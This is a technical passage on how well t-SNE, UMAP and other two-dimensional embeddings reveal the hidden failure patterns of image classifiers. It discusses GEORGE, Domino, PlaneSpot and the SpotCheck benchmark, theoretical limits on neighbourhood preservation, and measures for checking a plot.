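A class can look like a single point next to the other classes and still have internal structure. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until the representations collapsed. A PCA plot of all the training images showed five clusters. When they ran t-SNE on one merged class at a time, each split into two clear clusters matching the original classes. t-SNE can magnify small differences because it sets the width of each point's neighborhood according to the local density.

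To measure how much had survived, Yang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide each two-dimensional plot into two groups, then trained a linear classifier on the full representation with these groups as labels. The classifier was more than 93% accurate on the original ten-class test set, about as good as a network trained on all ten labels. Since the clusters came from training images, the distinction had carried over to new photographs. The structure remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

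However, airplanes and dogs are easy to tell apart. When Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, whose 20 broad classes each contain five related ones, some of the related classes stayed mixed, including bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. When the same 100 classes were grouped at random instead, they separated much better. ResNet and DenseNet kept the fine structure, but VGG, an older design, did not. Zebras at night and zebras by day are probably hard to separate, like bicycles and motorcycles. If the classifier does much worse at night, the accuracy gap guarantees some separation, but perhaps not a visible cluster.

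### GEORGE and the blond men of CelebA

GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, looks for hidden groups in a classifier's representation and uses them to train a better classifier. It first trains a network on the ordinary class labels. Within each class, it reduces the dimension of the training images' representations and clusters them with a Gaussian mixture model. It then trains a second network to minimise the loss on whichever cluster has the highest loss.

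GEORGE reduces the representation either with UMAP or to a single number, the "loss component", which is the representation's distance from the boundary between the two classes. It picks the option with the higher silhouette score, which compares each image's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster and runs from −1 to 1.

The table gives the best-matching cluster for several groups on which the first network did poorly, again on training images. The precision and the share found are minimums that 70% of training runs reached for the biopsied lesions, 80% for the digit and 100% for the rest.

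| Hidden group | Share of its class | Input to the clustering | Precision | Share of the group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The digit 8, made rare, among digits from 5 to 9 | 1.2% | UMAP, 2 numbers | 0.54 | 74% |
| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | UMAP, 2 numbers | 0.77 | 92% |
| Land birds on water | 5% | Loss component, 1 number | 0.33 | 93% |
| Water birds on land | 5% | Loss component, 1 number | 0.19 | 91% |
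| Blond men | 6% | Loss component, 1 number | 0.14 | 88% |
| Blond men, external representation | 6% | No reduction, 2,048 numbers | 0.93 | 68% |

On CelebA, the task was to classify people as blond or not blond. The first network was right on 95.7% of test images but only 40.3% of blond men. The best cluster captured 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of it. It would contain about 38% of all blond faces, most of them women, so an analyst looking through it would have little reason to suspect that the network was failing on men. Sohoni and colleagues then tried representations from BiT, a network others had trained on a huge collection of images, and obtained a cluster that was 93% men. Retraining with the BiT clusters raised accuracy on blond men to 87.3%, compared with 53.7% for the standard version of GEORGE.

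A network trained to classify hair colour can still separate blond men from blond women in its representation. Plumb and colleagues later plotted such a network's representation of the blond training images with scvis, coloured the points by confidence, and could clearly see the blond men. They also noticed that the network's average confidence was 50% on blond women playing sports, a failure that GEORGE had not reported.

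Together, the two results indicate that the steps after the representation caused most of the problem. GEORGE had reduced each CelebA image to one number, and a woman whose hair is hard to classify can have the same number as a blond man. Sohoni and colleagues say that clustering this number amounts to picking out the images that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. When they switched to BiT representations, they also left them unreduced and used a different clustering algorithm, so the comparison cannot show that the representation made the difference.

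The two studies do not match exactly. GEORGE's CelebA network used much stronger regularisation (a constraint on the size of a network's weights) than usual. Plumb and colleagues knew which group to look for, and they did not measure the precision of the region where they found it. Their plot shows that blond men can remain visible in two dimensions, but not that an analyst who didn't know to look for them would have found them.

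GEORGE's method for choosing between representations also failed here. BiT gave better clusters on CelebA but had the lower silhouette score, so the method would not have selected it.

### The classifier's own representation or an external one

The case for using the classifier's own representation is that it contains everything the last layer uses, so every failure leaves some trace in it, including failures nobody would think to describe. On generated images, Plumb and colleagues found that methods using this representation were less sensitive to which features defined the failure, such as texture or the presence of another object. An external representation may not contain everything the last layer uses. BiT did worse than the classifiers' own representations on every dataset of Sohoni and colleagues except CelebA, and the rare 8s never formed a separate cluster in BiT's representation.

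The case for an external representation is that a candidate group needs a description. CLIP, which Domino uses, learned from images and captions on the web, so it tends to place images together when people would describe them in similar words. A classifier's own representation may not group images this way. Fog and a fence may both hide a zebra's stripes, so the classifier could represent the two kinds of image similarly. CLIP is more likely to separate them, and someone collecting more training photographs needs to know that there are two kinds.

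CLIP's groupings do not always match a classifier's failures. If a classifier depends on a faint scanner artefact that is absent from captions, CLIP may scatter the affected images among the others. It may also separate groups that look distinct to people but on which the classifier performs equally well. Plumb and colleagues suspect that CLIP suits ordinary photographs better than generated images because it was trained mostly on photographs, and their results from swapping representations fit this explanation.

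### Subtracting the class mean

An external representation has a further problem when an analyst embeds several classes together. The main object tends to dominate, so the images cluster by class, and a failure that affects many classes ends up in many places. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, try to remove the object by subtracting the average representation of its class. They assume that the representation $e_x$ of an image is roughly the sum of a part $u_c$ for the class and a part $s_x$ for the surroundings. The class average is then $u_c+\bar{s}_c$, with $\bar{s}_c$ standing for the average surroundings of that class, and subtraction leaves

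$$e_x-(u_c+\bar{s}_c)\approx s_x-\bar{s}_c.$$

*BioCLIP 2* (2025) provides some support for the assumption. The model, trained on images of organisms and their species names, represents differences within a species in directions perpendicular to the differences between species.

Alblas and colleagues tested the method on 887 photographs of 93 dog breeds, using a CLIP-type model. They reduced the remainders to ten dimensions with UMAP, clustered them, and had a language model describe a collage of images from each cluster. Subtraction lowered the silhouette score of the breeds from 0.64 to −0.13, so the breeds no longer formed separate groups. The nine new clusters included dogs in snow, puppies, and dogs at shows, but 53% of the photographs belonged to no cluster.

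The classifier was 90% accurate overall but 71% accurate on the weakest cluster, which the language model described as having cluttered backgrounds and low resolution. This cluster had 14 images, four of them misclassified. A classifier with 90% accuracy makes at least four errors on 14 random images about 4% of the time, so one such result among nine clusters may be chance.

The method did little for 289 pictures of military vehicles from three videos. The images clustered largely by video, and subtraction barely changed how strongly they grouped by class. Alblas and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few such vehicles in training and that the surroundings varied too little. Variety matters because if every picture of a tank has snow in it, the class average contains the snow, and subtraction removes it along with the tank. Even with more variety, a husky in snow may end up with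 almost no remainder, while a chihuahua in snow has a large one, so pictures with the same surroundings can end up in different places.

Subtraction moves every image in a class by the same amount, so the straight-line distances between those images do not change. It therefore cannot reveal a failure pattern to an analyst who embeds each class separately, as PlaneSpot does.

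## What two dimensions preserve and what they distort

A two-dimensional plot can hide a failure pattern that is separate in the original representation, depending on which properties of the data the reduction preserves. Five properties matter to an analyst.

| Feature | A plot that preserves it |
|---|---|
| Neighbours | places the images most similar to a given image closest to it |
| Cluster membership | shows each cluster as one island, with no other images in it |
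| Gaps | places clusters further apart the more they differ |
| Density | draws a loose cluster larger than a tight one of as many images |
| Outliers | leaves unusual images far from everything else |

A plot can preserve clusters while losing nearest neighbours, or the reverse. For example, a plot of 1,000 zebra photographs might show the 950 taken by day and the 50 taken at night as two separate islands. Shuffling the night images among their positions would leave every image in the right cluster, but on average only 4.6 of a night image's 15 nearest neighbours in the plot would be among its true 15. Cutting the day island in two and moving the halves apart would preserve most neighbours, since only images along the cut would lose any, but an analyst would count three kinds of photograph instead of two.

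Someone looking for failure patterns by eye relies mostly on which points cluster together. PlaneSpot also relies on gaps and density, because it fits a Gaussian mixture model to the coordinates.

### When t-SNE provably separates clusters

The main positive results concern early exaggeration, the opening stage of t-SNE, in which the algorithm multiplies all affinities by a factor $\eta$. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that this stage pulls each cluster into a small ball, under three conditions. The first is that every pair of images in the cluster $C$ has an affinity of at least

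$$p_{ij}\ge\frac{1}{10\,n\,|C|}.$$

An image's affinities add up to about $1/n$, so this is a tenth of what each pair would get if the image divided its affinity equally within the cluster. The second condition is that $\eta$, multiplied by the step size $h$ and by an image's total affinity to its own cluster, lies between 0.01 and 0.9. The third is that all points start close to the centre of the plot. The cluster's diameter then shrinks exponentially until it is at most

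$$c\,h\Bigl(\eta\sum_{j\notin C}p_{ij}+\frac1n\Bigr),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The less affinity the images have to other clusters, the tighter the ball. The result applies to one cluster at a time, so it can hold for a distinct failure pattern in an otherwise shapeless class.

The usual settings, a factor of 12 and a step size of 200, meet the second condition for up to about 20,000 images. The first condition is harder to meet. At a perplexity of 30, nearly all the affinity of an image in a cluster of 1,000 goes to a few dozen others, so the affinity between most pairs is far below the minimum. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) remark in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that a sensible perplexity is roughly the expected cluster size. No single perplexity suits a class made up of one common kind of image and one rare failure, because the two clusters differ too much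 in size.

Two small balls might also land in the same place. Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely with a random start but did not rule it out. Arora and colleagues ruled it out with high probability for clusters that meet certain conditions. The $n$ images must form $k$ clusters of at least $0.1\,n/k$ images each. Each cluster needs a scale $b$ such that every image has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of $b$, and any two images in the cluster have a squared distance of at least $b/(1+\gamma)$. Images in different clusters must have a squared distance of at least $(1+\gamma\log n)$ times the larger of the two scales. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, early exaggeration ends with every image at most half as far from each member of its own cluster as from any image outside it in the embedding.

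For 5,000 images and $\gamma=0.1$, images in different clusters need to be only 1.36 times as far apart as typical images in the same cluster. The condition within clusters is strict because no two images may be closer than 95% of the typical distance, so one pair of near-duplicate photographs violates it. The size condition excludes rare patterns, since with two clusters the smaller must contain at least 5% of the images.

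The theorem also requires $\eta$ to be far above $k^2\sqrt{n}\log n$ and far below $n$. For three clusters and 5,000 images, the lower limit is 5,420, which is more than $n$, so no value of $\eta$ qualifies. The proof therefore explains why t-SNE can separate clusters, but doesn't guarantee that it will for datasets of the size PlaneSpot usually handles.

The analysis by Arora and colleagues explains why t-SNE succeeds where linear projections fail. To separate bell-shaped clouds in $d$ dimensions, t-SNE needs their centres to be about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which is about 5 for $d=512$. A random linear projection needs about $\sqrt d$, or 23, to separate 99% of the points. The analysis also proves that t-SNE can reveal a tight cloud inside a wider one with the same centre, if the outer cloud is 1.5 to 10 times as wide. A failure pattern could have this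 form if its images are much more alike than the rest of their class.

*Theoretical Foundations of t-SNE for Visualizing High-Dimensional Clustered Data* (Cai and Ma, 2022) showed that for large datasets, t-SNE's early exaggeration stage amounts to spectral clustering, a standard method that groups points by the links between neighbours. An analyst who finds the same groups with t-SNE and spectral clustering may therefore have run nearly the same calculation twice, as Linderman and Steinerberger warn. Coda and colleagues add that if the data are only weakly clustered, early exaggeration creates false clusters when it runs too long.

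### The finished plot

These theorems cover the plot at the end of early exaggeration, but analysts look at the plot after hundreds of further steps. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) studied the arrangement that minimises the objective, whether or not the algorithm finds it. When all points are equally far apart, all affinities are equal, and the best arrangement puts every point in the same spot. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, with one fixed width for all points, they proved that the best arrangement puts almost all the points in a tiny ball.

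This seems to contradict the positive theorem of Arora and colleagues. Removing a thin band around the sphere's equator leaves two caps, which the theorem suggests t-SNE will separate, yet the best arrangement still collapses. Li and Mossel see three ways to reconcile the results. Both may hold, with the caps separate inside the tiny ball but the neighbours within each cap wrong. The later steps of t-SNE may spoil a good early plot. Or the algorithm may stop at a local minimum that is more useful than the global one. Their numerical examples mostly support the first explanation. In that case, the separation between groups in a t-SNE plot can be right even though positions within each group mean little.

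Analysts also cannot rely on the value of t-SNE's objective to pick the best plot. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, found that a lower value can go with worse clusters, as earlier experiments on real data had. They then studied an idealised version of t-SNE for infinitely many points spread symmetrically around a centre. Relying on two unproven conjectures, they derived infinitely many arrangements in which the objective's gradient is zero, so gradient descent would not move any point. Some show clusters that the data do not contain. These arrangements need not be stable, so the result doesn't prove that t-SNE ends up in one.

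t-SNE can also distort gradual differences. Linderman and Steinerberger ran standard t-SNE on points along a simple line in three dimensions, and the line became so tangled that later steps could not straighten it. Early exaggeration recovered the line with $\eta$ near $n/10$ and a step size near 1. Photographs taken between noon and midnight may form such a line in the representation, and a break in the plotted line would look like a boundary between two kinds of image.

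### Strong and weak clusters with the same plot

The silhouette score that GEORGE uses has a simple formula. For image $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other images in its cluster, and $b_i$ the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The image's score is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)},$$

and the score of a dataset is the average over its images. It is near 1 for tight clusters far apart, near 0 for clusters with hardly any separation, and negative if images tend to be closer to another cluster than to their own.

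Bergam and colleagues proved that datasets with almost any value of this score can produce the same t-SNE plot. For any clustered dataset and any fraction, there is another dataset with that fraction of the original's score and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity.

Suppose all squared distances are 1 within groups and 4 between them. The distances are 1 and 2, so the silhouette score is $(2-1)/2=0.5$. Now add 100 to every squared distance. The distances become $\sqrt{101}\approx10.05$ and $\sqrt{104}\approx10.20$, and the score falls to about 0.015. But the affinities stay the same, because the added constant cancels:

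$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+100)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-(d_{ik}^2+100)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The old widths $\sigma_i$ still give the chosen perplexity, so the algorithm selects them again. Because t-SNE uses the data only to compute the affinities, the set of possible plots is unchanged.

UMAP has a similar limitation. Its weights depend on how much further away a neighbour is than the nearest one, so adding a constant to the distances themselves doesn't change its graph. But adding 10 to distances of 1 and 2 lowers the silhouette score from 0.5 to 0.08.

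A plot of a 512-number representation can exaggerate clusters considerably, though less than the theorem allows. To add exactly 100 to every squared distance, one can move each image $\sqrt{50}$ along its own direction, perpendicular to everything else. This takes about as many dimensions as there are images, and ResNet-18 has only 512. Independent noise in all 512 entries has almost the same effect, because the squared distances it adds typically vary by only 6% around their average. At an average of 100, that variation would hide the difference between 1 and 4, but at an average of 10, most of the difference would remain, with a silhouette score of 0.11. In experiments on 1,000 points, Bergam and colleagues found that reducing the data with PCA first removed the exact equality, but datasets with very different scores still produced similar plots.

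The theorem is only a limited problem for finding failures, because adding a constant to the distances does not change their order. Each image keeps its neighbours, and the islands contain the right images. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the constant may even help, because it filters out noise that adds a constant to the distances. But the remaining differences may be so small that they are due to chance. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equally distant points, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and obtained strikingly different plots depending on the changes they chose. UMAP was just as unstable on the same data. An analyst can guard against this by computing the silhouette score of the islands in the full representation.

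t-SNE also loses density, because it adapts its widths to each region. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists lost density among the known faults of UMAP and t-SNE, along with exaggerated differences between clusters and gradual transitions that do not exist.

### Outliers and central points

However far away an outlier is, its affinities to the other points sum to more than $1/2n$, and t-SNE has to place it near some of them to match that sum. Bergam and colleagues used this to limit how isolated a point can be in a t-SNE plot. They measured isolation as the width of the widest empty strip separating one point from all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if that diameter is less than 1). This ratio can be arbitrarily large in the original data, but it cannot exceed about 3.3 in a finished t-SNE plot with many points, and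 in practice it was seldom above 0.2.

One test used 5,000 ordinary and 50 fraudulent records of financial transactions, each with 30 entries. Every fraudulent record was an outlier in the original data. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the ordinary ones, while t-SNE mixed them in.

The experiment used only one dataset, and the frauds were probably extreme in the directions PCA keeps. PCA would probably lose a milder rare pattern, because such a pattern adds little variance. But the experiment shows that a t-SNE plot with no remote points is not evidence that the data have none. t-SNE can also make scattered outliers look like compact groups, as it did with those of Ding and colleagues.

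A single point in the middle of the data can distort a t-SNE plot more than many distant outliers. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clouds. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, points from the same cloud are about 63 apart but only about 45 from its centre, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and reduced their affinity to their own clusters. With 2,225 news articles on five topics, adding 220 such points halved the plot's silhouette score, whereas adding 1,100 distant outliers did not degrade the clusters. A single central point disrupted UMAP less than t-SNE.

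### Can a plane keep neighbours together?

All of this concerns particular algorithms, and a better algorithm might avoid the problems. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, looked for limits that hold for every algorithm. They represent a dataset as a graph with a link between each pair of neighbours. A plot preserves the graph with margin $\beta$ if there is a radius $r$ such that

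- neighbours lie less than $r$ apart, and
- non-neighbours lie at least $\beta r$ apart.

With $\beta=1$, linking every pair of points less than $r$ apart recovers the graph. With $\beta=0.5$, some non-neighbours may be closer together than some neighbours.

They measure the room in a space by its doubling dimension, the smallest whole number $D$ such that $2^D$ balls of half the radius can cover any ball. Covering a disc takes at least seven discs of half its radius, which is more than $2^2$, and $2^3$ are enough. The plane's doubling dimension is therefore 3. For all but a tiny share of the graphs on $n$ points, Snoeck and colleagues proved that

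$$D\ \ge\ \frac{\log n-2\log 2}{2\log(8/\beta)}.$$

The bound grows with $n$, so for large enough datasets no fixed space, including the plane, can represent most graphs. However, the bound is weak for datasets of realistic size.

| Images | Minimum $D$ at $\beta=1$ | Minimum $D$ at $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 50,000 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

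This theorem rules out a perfect two-dimensional plot only when the number of images $n$ exceeds $4(8/\beta)^6$, which is just over a million at $\beta=1$ and 67 million at $\beta=0.5$. A single class has only a few thousand images, so the theorem does not rule out a perfect plot of that class.

The bound is so low because it covers every kind of space, however unusual its distances. Snoeck and colleagues have a much stronger result for Euclidean spaces, such as the plane. At $\beta=1$, almost all graphs need at least $n/15-1/4$ dimensions. This rules out the plane for almost all graphs from about 50 points on, and 5,000 points require at least 333 dimensions.

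But "almost all graphs" means graphs in which a coin toss decides whether two points are neighbours. In such a graph, each of 5,000 images has about 2,500 neighbours, whereas t-SNE and UMAP work with a few dozen. For 7,700 images, the theorem's lower bound is 513 dimensions. A graph that links all images closer than some distance in a learned 512-dimensional representation fits in 512 dimensions, so it must be one of the rare graphs to which the bound does not apply.

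Graphs in which each point has few neighbours are a closer match. For almost all graphs in which every point has exactly 16 neighbours, the bound of Snoeck and colleagues for general spaces is 1.4 at 5,000 images and 2.5 at a million, and it exceeds 3 only at about 20 million. These graphs are still random, so at 5,000 images two neighbours of the same image are neighbours of each other only about 0.3% of the time, whereas in a learned representation two images that both resemble a third usually resemble each other. Snoeck and colleagues also analysed random graphs with clusters. For 5,000 images in ten equal clusters, with 90% of pairs inside a cluster linked and 5% of pairs across clusters linked, their bound is 1.1.

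A simpler obstacle, which real data could well contain, is an image with six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. At $\beta=1$ in the plane, an image can have at most five such neighbours, because any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the image, and six such angles would add up to more than 360 degrees. An image near the average of a varied class could easily have six neighbours that have nothing else in common.

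An analyst therefore has to measure whether a plane can preserve the neighbourhoods in a given representation. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what share of the neighbourhoods a plane can preserve when it cannot preserve them all, and how that share changes for data that vary smoothly along a few dimensions. Both questions would matter more to an analyst than the limits for random graphs.

### The dispute over single-cell plots

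Biologists have disagreed about the use of these plots in single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and use t-SNE or UMAP to look for cell types. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data, and that the distortions make the plots counterproductive for exploration. They considered the plots as arbitrary as forcing the cells into the shape of an elephant, and recommended more targeted analyses that start from a hypothesis.

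Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that this conclusion depended on inadequate measures of quality. They agreed that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but found that the plots contained useful biological information when they measured whether cells keep their neighbours and stay with others of their type.

Critics and defenders of two-dimensional plots disagree mostly about which features a plot has to preserve, and how well, to be worth looking at. Suppose a plot of 5,000 cells keeps 30% of each cell's 15 nearest neighbours. A critic can point out that it gets most neighbours wrong, while a defender can reply that it keeps 100 times as many as a random arrangement, which would keep 0.3%.

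The defenders' measures are more relevant to finding failure patterns, since an analyst needs similar images to end up together and rarely needs accurate distances. Starting from a hypothesis is also hard when nobody suspects the failure. But the biologists had names for many of their cell types and could check the plot against them, whereas nobody has labels for an unknown failure pattern. A plot that keeps the known types together may still scatter a rare unknown one.

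de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, reviewed the wider field, tested popular methods on a variety of datasets and drew up a list of best practices. They describe the research as fragmented and say that its unresolved debates have left users without clear guidance. The 21 authors include Kobak, who co-wrote the reply to Chari and Pachter, and McInnes, who co-developed UMAP, so the review comes largely from people who build and use these methods.

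### Checking a given plot

The usual measures of whether a plot keeps neighbours are trustworthiness and continuity. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are images that are among the $k$ nearest to image $i$ in the plot but not in the representation. Let $U_i$ be the set of false neighbours of $i$, and let $r_{ij}$ be the rank of $j$ in the representation, with 1 for the image nearest to $i$. Then

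$$T=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in U_i}(r_{ij}-k).$$

The factor in front scales $T$ to between 0 and 1, and a false neighbour lowers $T$ more the further away it is in the representation. Continuity swaps the roles of plot and representation, so it falls when the plot moves true neighbours away.

Trustworthiness and continuity are both averages, so they can hide a rare pattern just as overall accuracy hides a rare failure. Suppose a plot of 1,000 images is perfect except that it scatters the 20 images of one pattern at random. With $k=10$, trustworthiness is still about 0.98 overall but only about 0.5 for those 20 images, so an analyst should also compute it separately for the images that the classifier gets wrong. Continuity also hardly changes when a plot cuts a large cluster in two, because only the images along the cut lose neighbours.

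An analyst can check a suspicious island more directly by comparing it with the full representation. Suppose an island has 40 of the 5,000 images. For each of the 40, the analyst uses all 512 numbers to find the 15 nearest neighbours and calculates the share that are in the island. For 40 images picked at random, the share would be about 0.8%. A share that low exposes an island of unrelated outliers, or a dense patch in a PCA plot where separate groups overlap. The same search finds images that belong with the island but were plotted elsewhere. A high share does not show that the island is a complete group, because an arbitrary half of a large cluster would also have a high share. An island of fewer than 16 images cannot reach 100%. If the representation itself has discarded a distinction, comparing the plot with it cannot reveal the loss.

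van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, look for the step at which a group was lost. Given a label for each image, they score the links that t-SNE or UMAP computes between neighbours, before any drawing takes place. Their precision, which is different from the precision of a candidate group, is the share of an image's link weight that goes to images with the same label. An image with links of weight 0.9 and 0.6 to its own kind and 0.5 to another has a precision of 0.75. In the more lenient version of their recall, an image scores 1 if it can reach every other image with its label through links between images with that label. If both scores are high and the plot still shows a split or mixed group, the drawing is at fault.

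They tested this on 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from the brain, labelled as belonging to eight bundles. In one UMAP plot, one bundle split another in two, although the recall of the divided bundle was very high. Another run with the same settings left it whole, so the split was an artifact of the embedding. For t-SNE, the usual perplexity of 30 broke bundles into pieces. In a search, the perplexity that best balanced the two scores was 606 for the whole dataset and 1,331 for one bundle on its own.

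The method needs labels, and an unknown failure pattern has none. If an analyst uses an island as the label, a high score proves little, because t-SNE built the island from the same links that the method scores. A low score is informative, because it means the plot grouped images that the links do not connect.

Running the program several times with different random seeds shows how stable a plot is, and it needs no labels. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets and found that the plots were much more stable for some datasets than for others. On one artificial dataset, even the number of visible clusters changed between runs. They suggest aligning the plots and placing each point at its median position, with an ellipse to show how much it moves between runs.

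A stable structure can still be an artifact. When Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP on points from a single bell-shaped cloud in three dimensions, the median of 1,000 plots was almost identical to any one of them, yet it showed dense and sparse areas that the cloud does not have, because UMAP was reproducing chance patterns in one random sample. Adding 1% or 5% noise to the data before each run reduced this effect and barely changed the usual quality scores. Adding more noise, or running UMAP on random subsets, preserved neighbours less well but often showed the broad layout better.

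Subsets are risky when the failure is rare, because a 10% subset contains on average only about one image from a failure pattern of 12 images. Repeated t-SNE runs on unchanged data cannot reveal exaggerated gaps, because every run starts from the same affinities, but the silhouette score in the full representation can.

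## Experiments on finding failure patterns in two dimensions

A plot that loses some neighbours is a problem for an analyst only if the loss hides failure patterns. Plumb and colleagues tested this directly by training networks with known failures and counting how many of those failures PlaneSpot recovered from a two-dimensional embedding.

### PlaneSpot clusters in three coordinates

PlaneSpot fits its Gaussian mixture to three coordinates for each image: the two from scvis, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the confidence multiplied by a weight $w$. The confidence adds information about the errors and makes a large difference. On the 20 networks that Plumb and colleagues used for tuning, PlaneSpot had a discovery rate of 0.95 with $w=0.025$, 0.88 with $w=0.05$ and 0.87 with $w=0.1$. With $w=0$, which leaves only the image's position in the plane, the rate was 0.57.

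Even with a weight of only 0.025, confidence can affect how images are grouped with coordinates that run from 0 to 1, because a standard Gaussian mixture measures distance relative to each cloud's width. If all the images in a cloud have confidences between 0.98 and 1, the cloud is at most 0.0005 wide in the third coordinate. An image with a confidence of 0.1 is then 0.022 away, more than 40 times that width, so the mixture is unlikely to put it in the same cloud.

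### SpotCheck

The networks came from SpotCheck, a test bed that generates simple pictures. Each picture has a white or grey background, with or without speckled noise, and may contain squares, rectangles, circles and text. The objects can be small or normal-sized, blue or orange, and plain or striped. A ResNet-18 classifier has to decide whether the picture contains a square.

Plumb and colleagues generated 100 configurations, each with a dataset, one to three failure patterns and a trained network. In each dataset, six to eight features vary at random. A pattern fixes five to seven feature values, for example a noisy background, an orange striped square and the presence of text. Each feature has two equally likely values, so every additional fixed value halves the share of pictures that match the pattern. A pattern that requires a square matches one in 16 of the pictures with squares if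 it fixes five values, and one in 64 if it fixes seven.

To plant a failure, Plumb and colleagues gave every training picture in the pattern the wrong label, while labelling the test pictures correctly. The trained networks were about 99% accurate outside the patterns and almost 0% accurate inside them. The networks were therefore very unlikely to have failures that nobody had planted, so Plumb and colleagues could compute a false discovery rate as well as a discovery rate.

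SpotCheck also excludes sets of patterns that could be divided in more than one way. Suppose a network fails on every picture that has stripes or a circle. One can describe its failures as "stripes" and "a circle without stripes", or as "a circle" and "stripes without a circle". If the benchmark's answer key contained the first description and a method returned the second, the method would score zero, because one of its groups would cover only half of the stripes pattern and the other would be split evenly between the two patterns. SpotCheck avoids this by requiring any two patterns in a network to have different values for at least two of the same features. The rule makes the scores fair, but it also prevents SpotCheck from testing methods on failures that blend into each other, which are the hardest to count.

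### Discovery rates on generated images

Plumb and colleagues gave each method the test pictures with squares and allowed it to return ten groups. They set the precision and coverage thresholds both to 0.8.

| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The standard errors of the discovery rates are 0.03 or 0.04, so PlaneSpot's lead over Spotlight is unlikely to be chance. All four methods did worse here than on the 20 tuning configurations, which is normal because their settings were the ones that happened to work best on those 20.

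When a network had more failure patterns, every method found a smaller share of them, and false discovery rates rose. Earlier evaluations had mostly used networks with a single planted failure, which is the easiest case. All the methods except Spotlight were worse at finding patterns defined by more feature values, which are rarer. Every method had trouble finding patterns that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture.

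PlaneSpot succeeds partly because these networks fail so completely on the pictures in their failure patterns. Suppose a network has one pattern and gets every picture in it wrong, along with 1% of the other pictures. If one in 16 pictures belongs to the pattern, it accounts for 87% of the errors, so an analyst could find it just by listing the errors. If one in 64 does, it accounts for only 61%, which is below the precision threshold. The embedding is therefore most useful for separating rare patterns from stray errors, and several patterns from one another.

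The choice of representation also explains much of the difference between the methods. When Plumb and colleagues replaced Domino's usual CLIP representation with the classifier's own, its discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, about the same as Spotlight's, and its false discovery rate fell to 0.02. This reduced PlaneSpot's lead over Domino in discovery rate from 0.24 to 0.08. The remaining difference is only about twice its standard error, and it could come from the clustering or the use of confidence as easily as from the reduction to two dimensions.

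### Varying the method and the number of dimensions

Plumb and colleagues tested the reduction more directly on 50 further configurations, changing it while keeping the rest of PlaneSpot the same.

| Reduction | Dimensions | Discovery rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| scvis | 2 | 0.85 | 0.045 |
| scvis | 4 | 0.86 | 0.043 |
| scvis | 8 | 0.66 | 0.059 |
| scvis | 16 | 0.53 | 0.066 |
| t-SNE | 2 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
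| PCA | 2 | 0.70 | 0.062 |

Four dimensions were no better than two, and eight and sixteen were clearly worse. The false discovery rate stayed below 0.03 in every version. In two dimensions, PCA did worse than the other two methods, as one would expect if rare patterns add little variance, but PlaneSpot still found most of the patterns with it.

It would be wrong to conclude that sixteen coordinates contain less information about the failures than two. The clustering also gets harder as dimensions are added. A cloud in a standard Gaussian mixture has a centre, a shape and a share of the images. In $D$ dimensions this takes

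$$D+\frac{D(D+1)}{2}+1$$

numbers, which is 10 for PlaneSpot's usual three coordinates but 171 for sixteen coordinates plus the confidence. The Bayesian information criterion, which PlaneSpot uses to choose the number of clouds, accepts another cloud only if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by at least half this number times $\ln n$. With 1,000 images, the minimum is about 35 in three dimensions and 590 in seventeen. A pattern of 16 images would have to contribute about 2 per image in the first case and 37 in the second. In seventeen dimensions, PlaneSpot may therefore leave a small pattern inside a larger cloud even if the pattern is well separated. The single confidence coordinate also has to compete with sixteen others instead of two.

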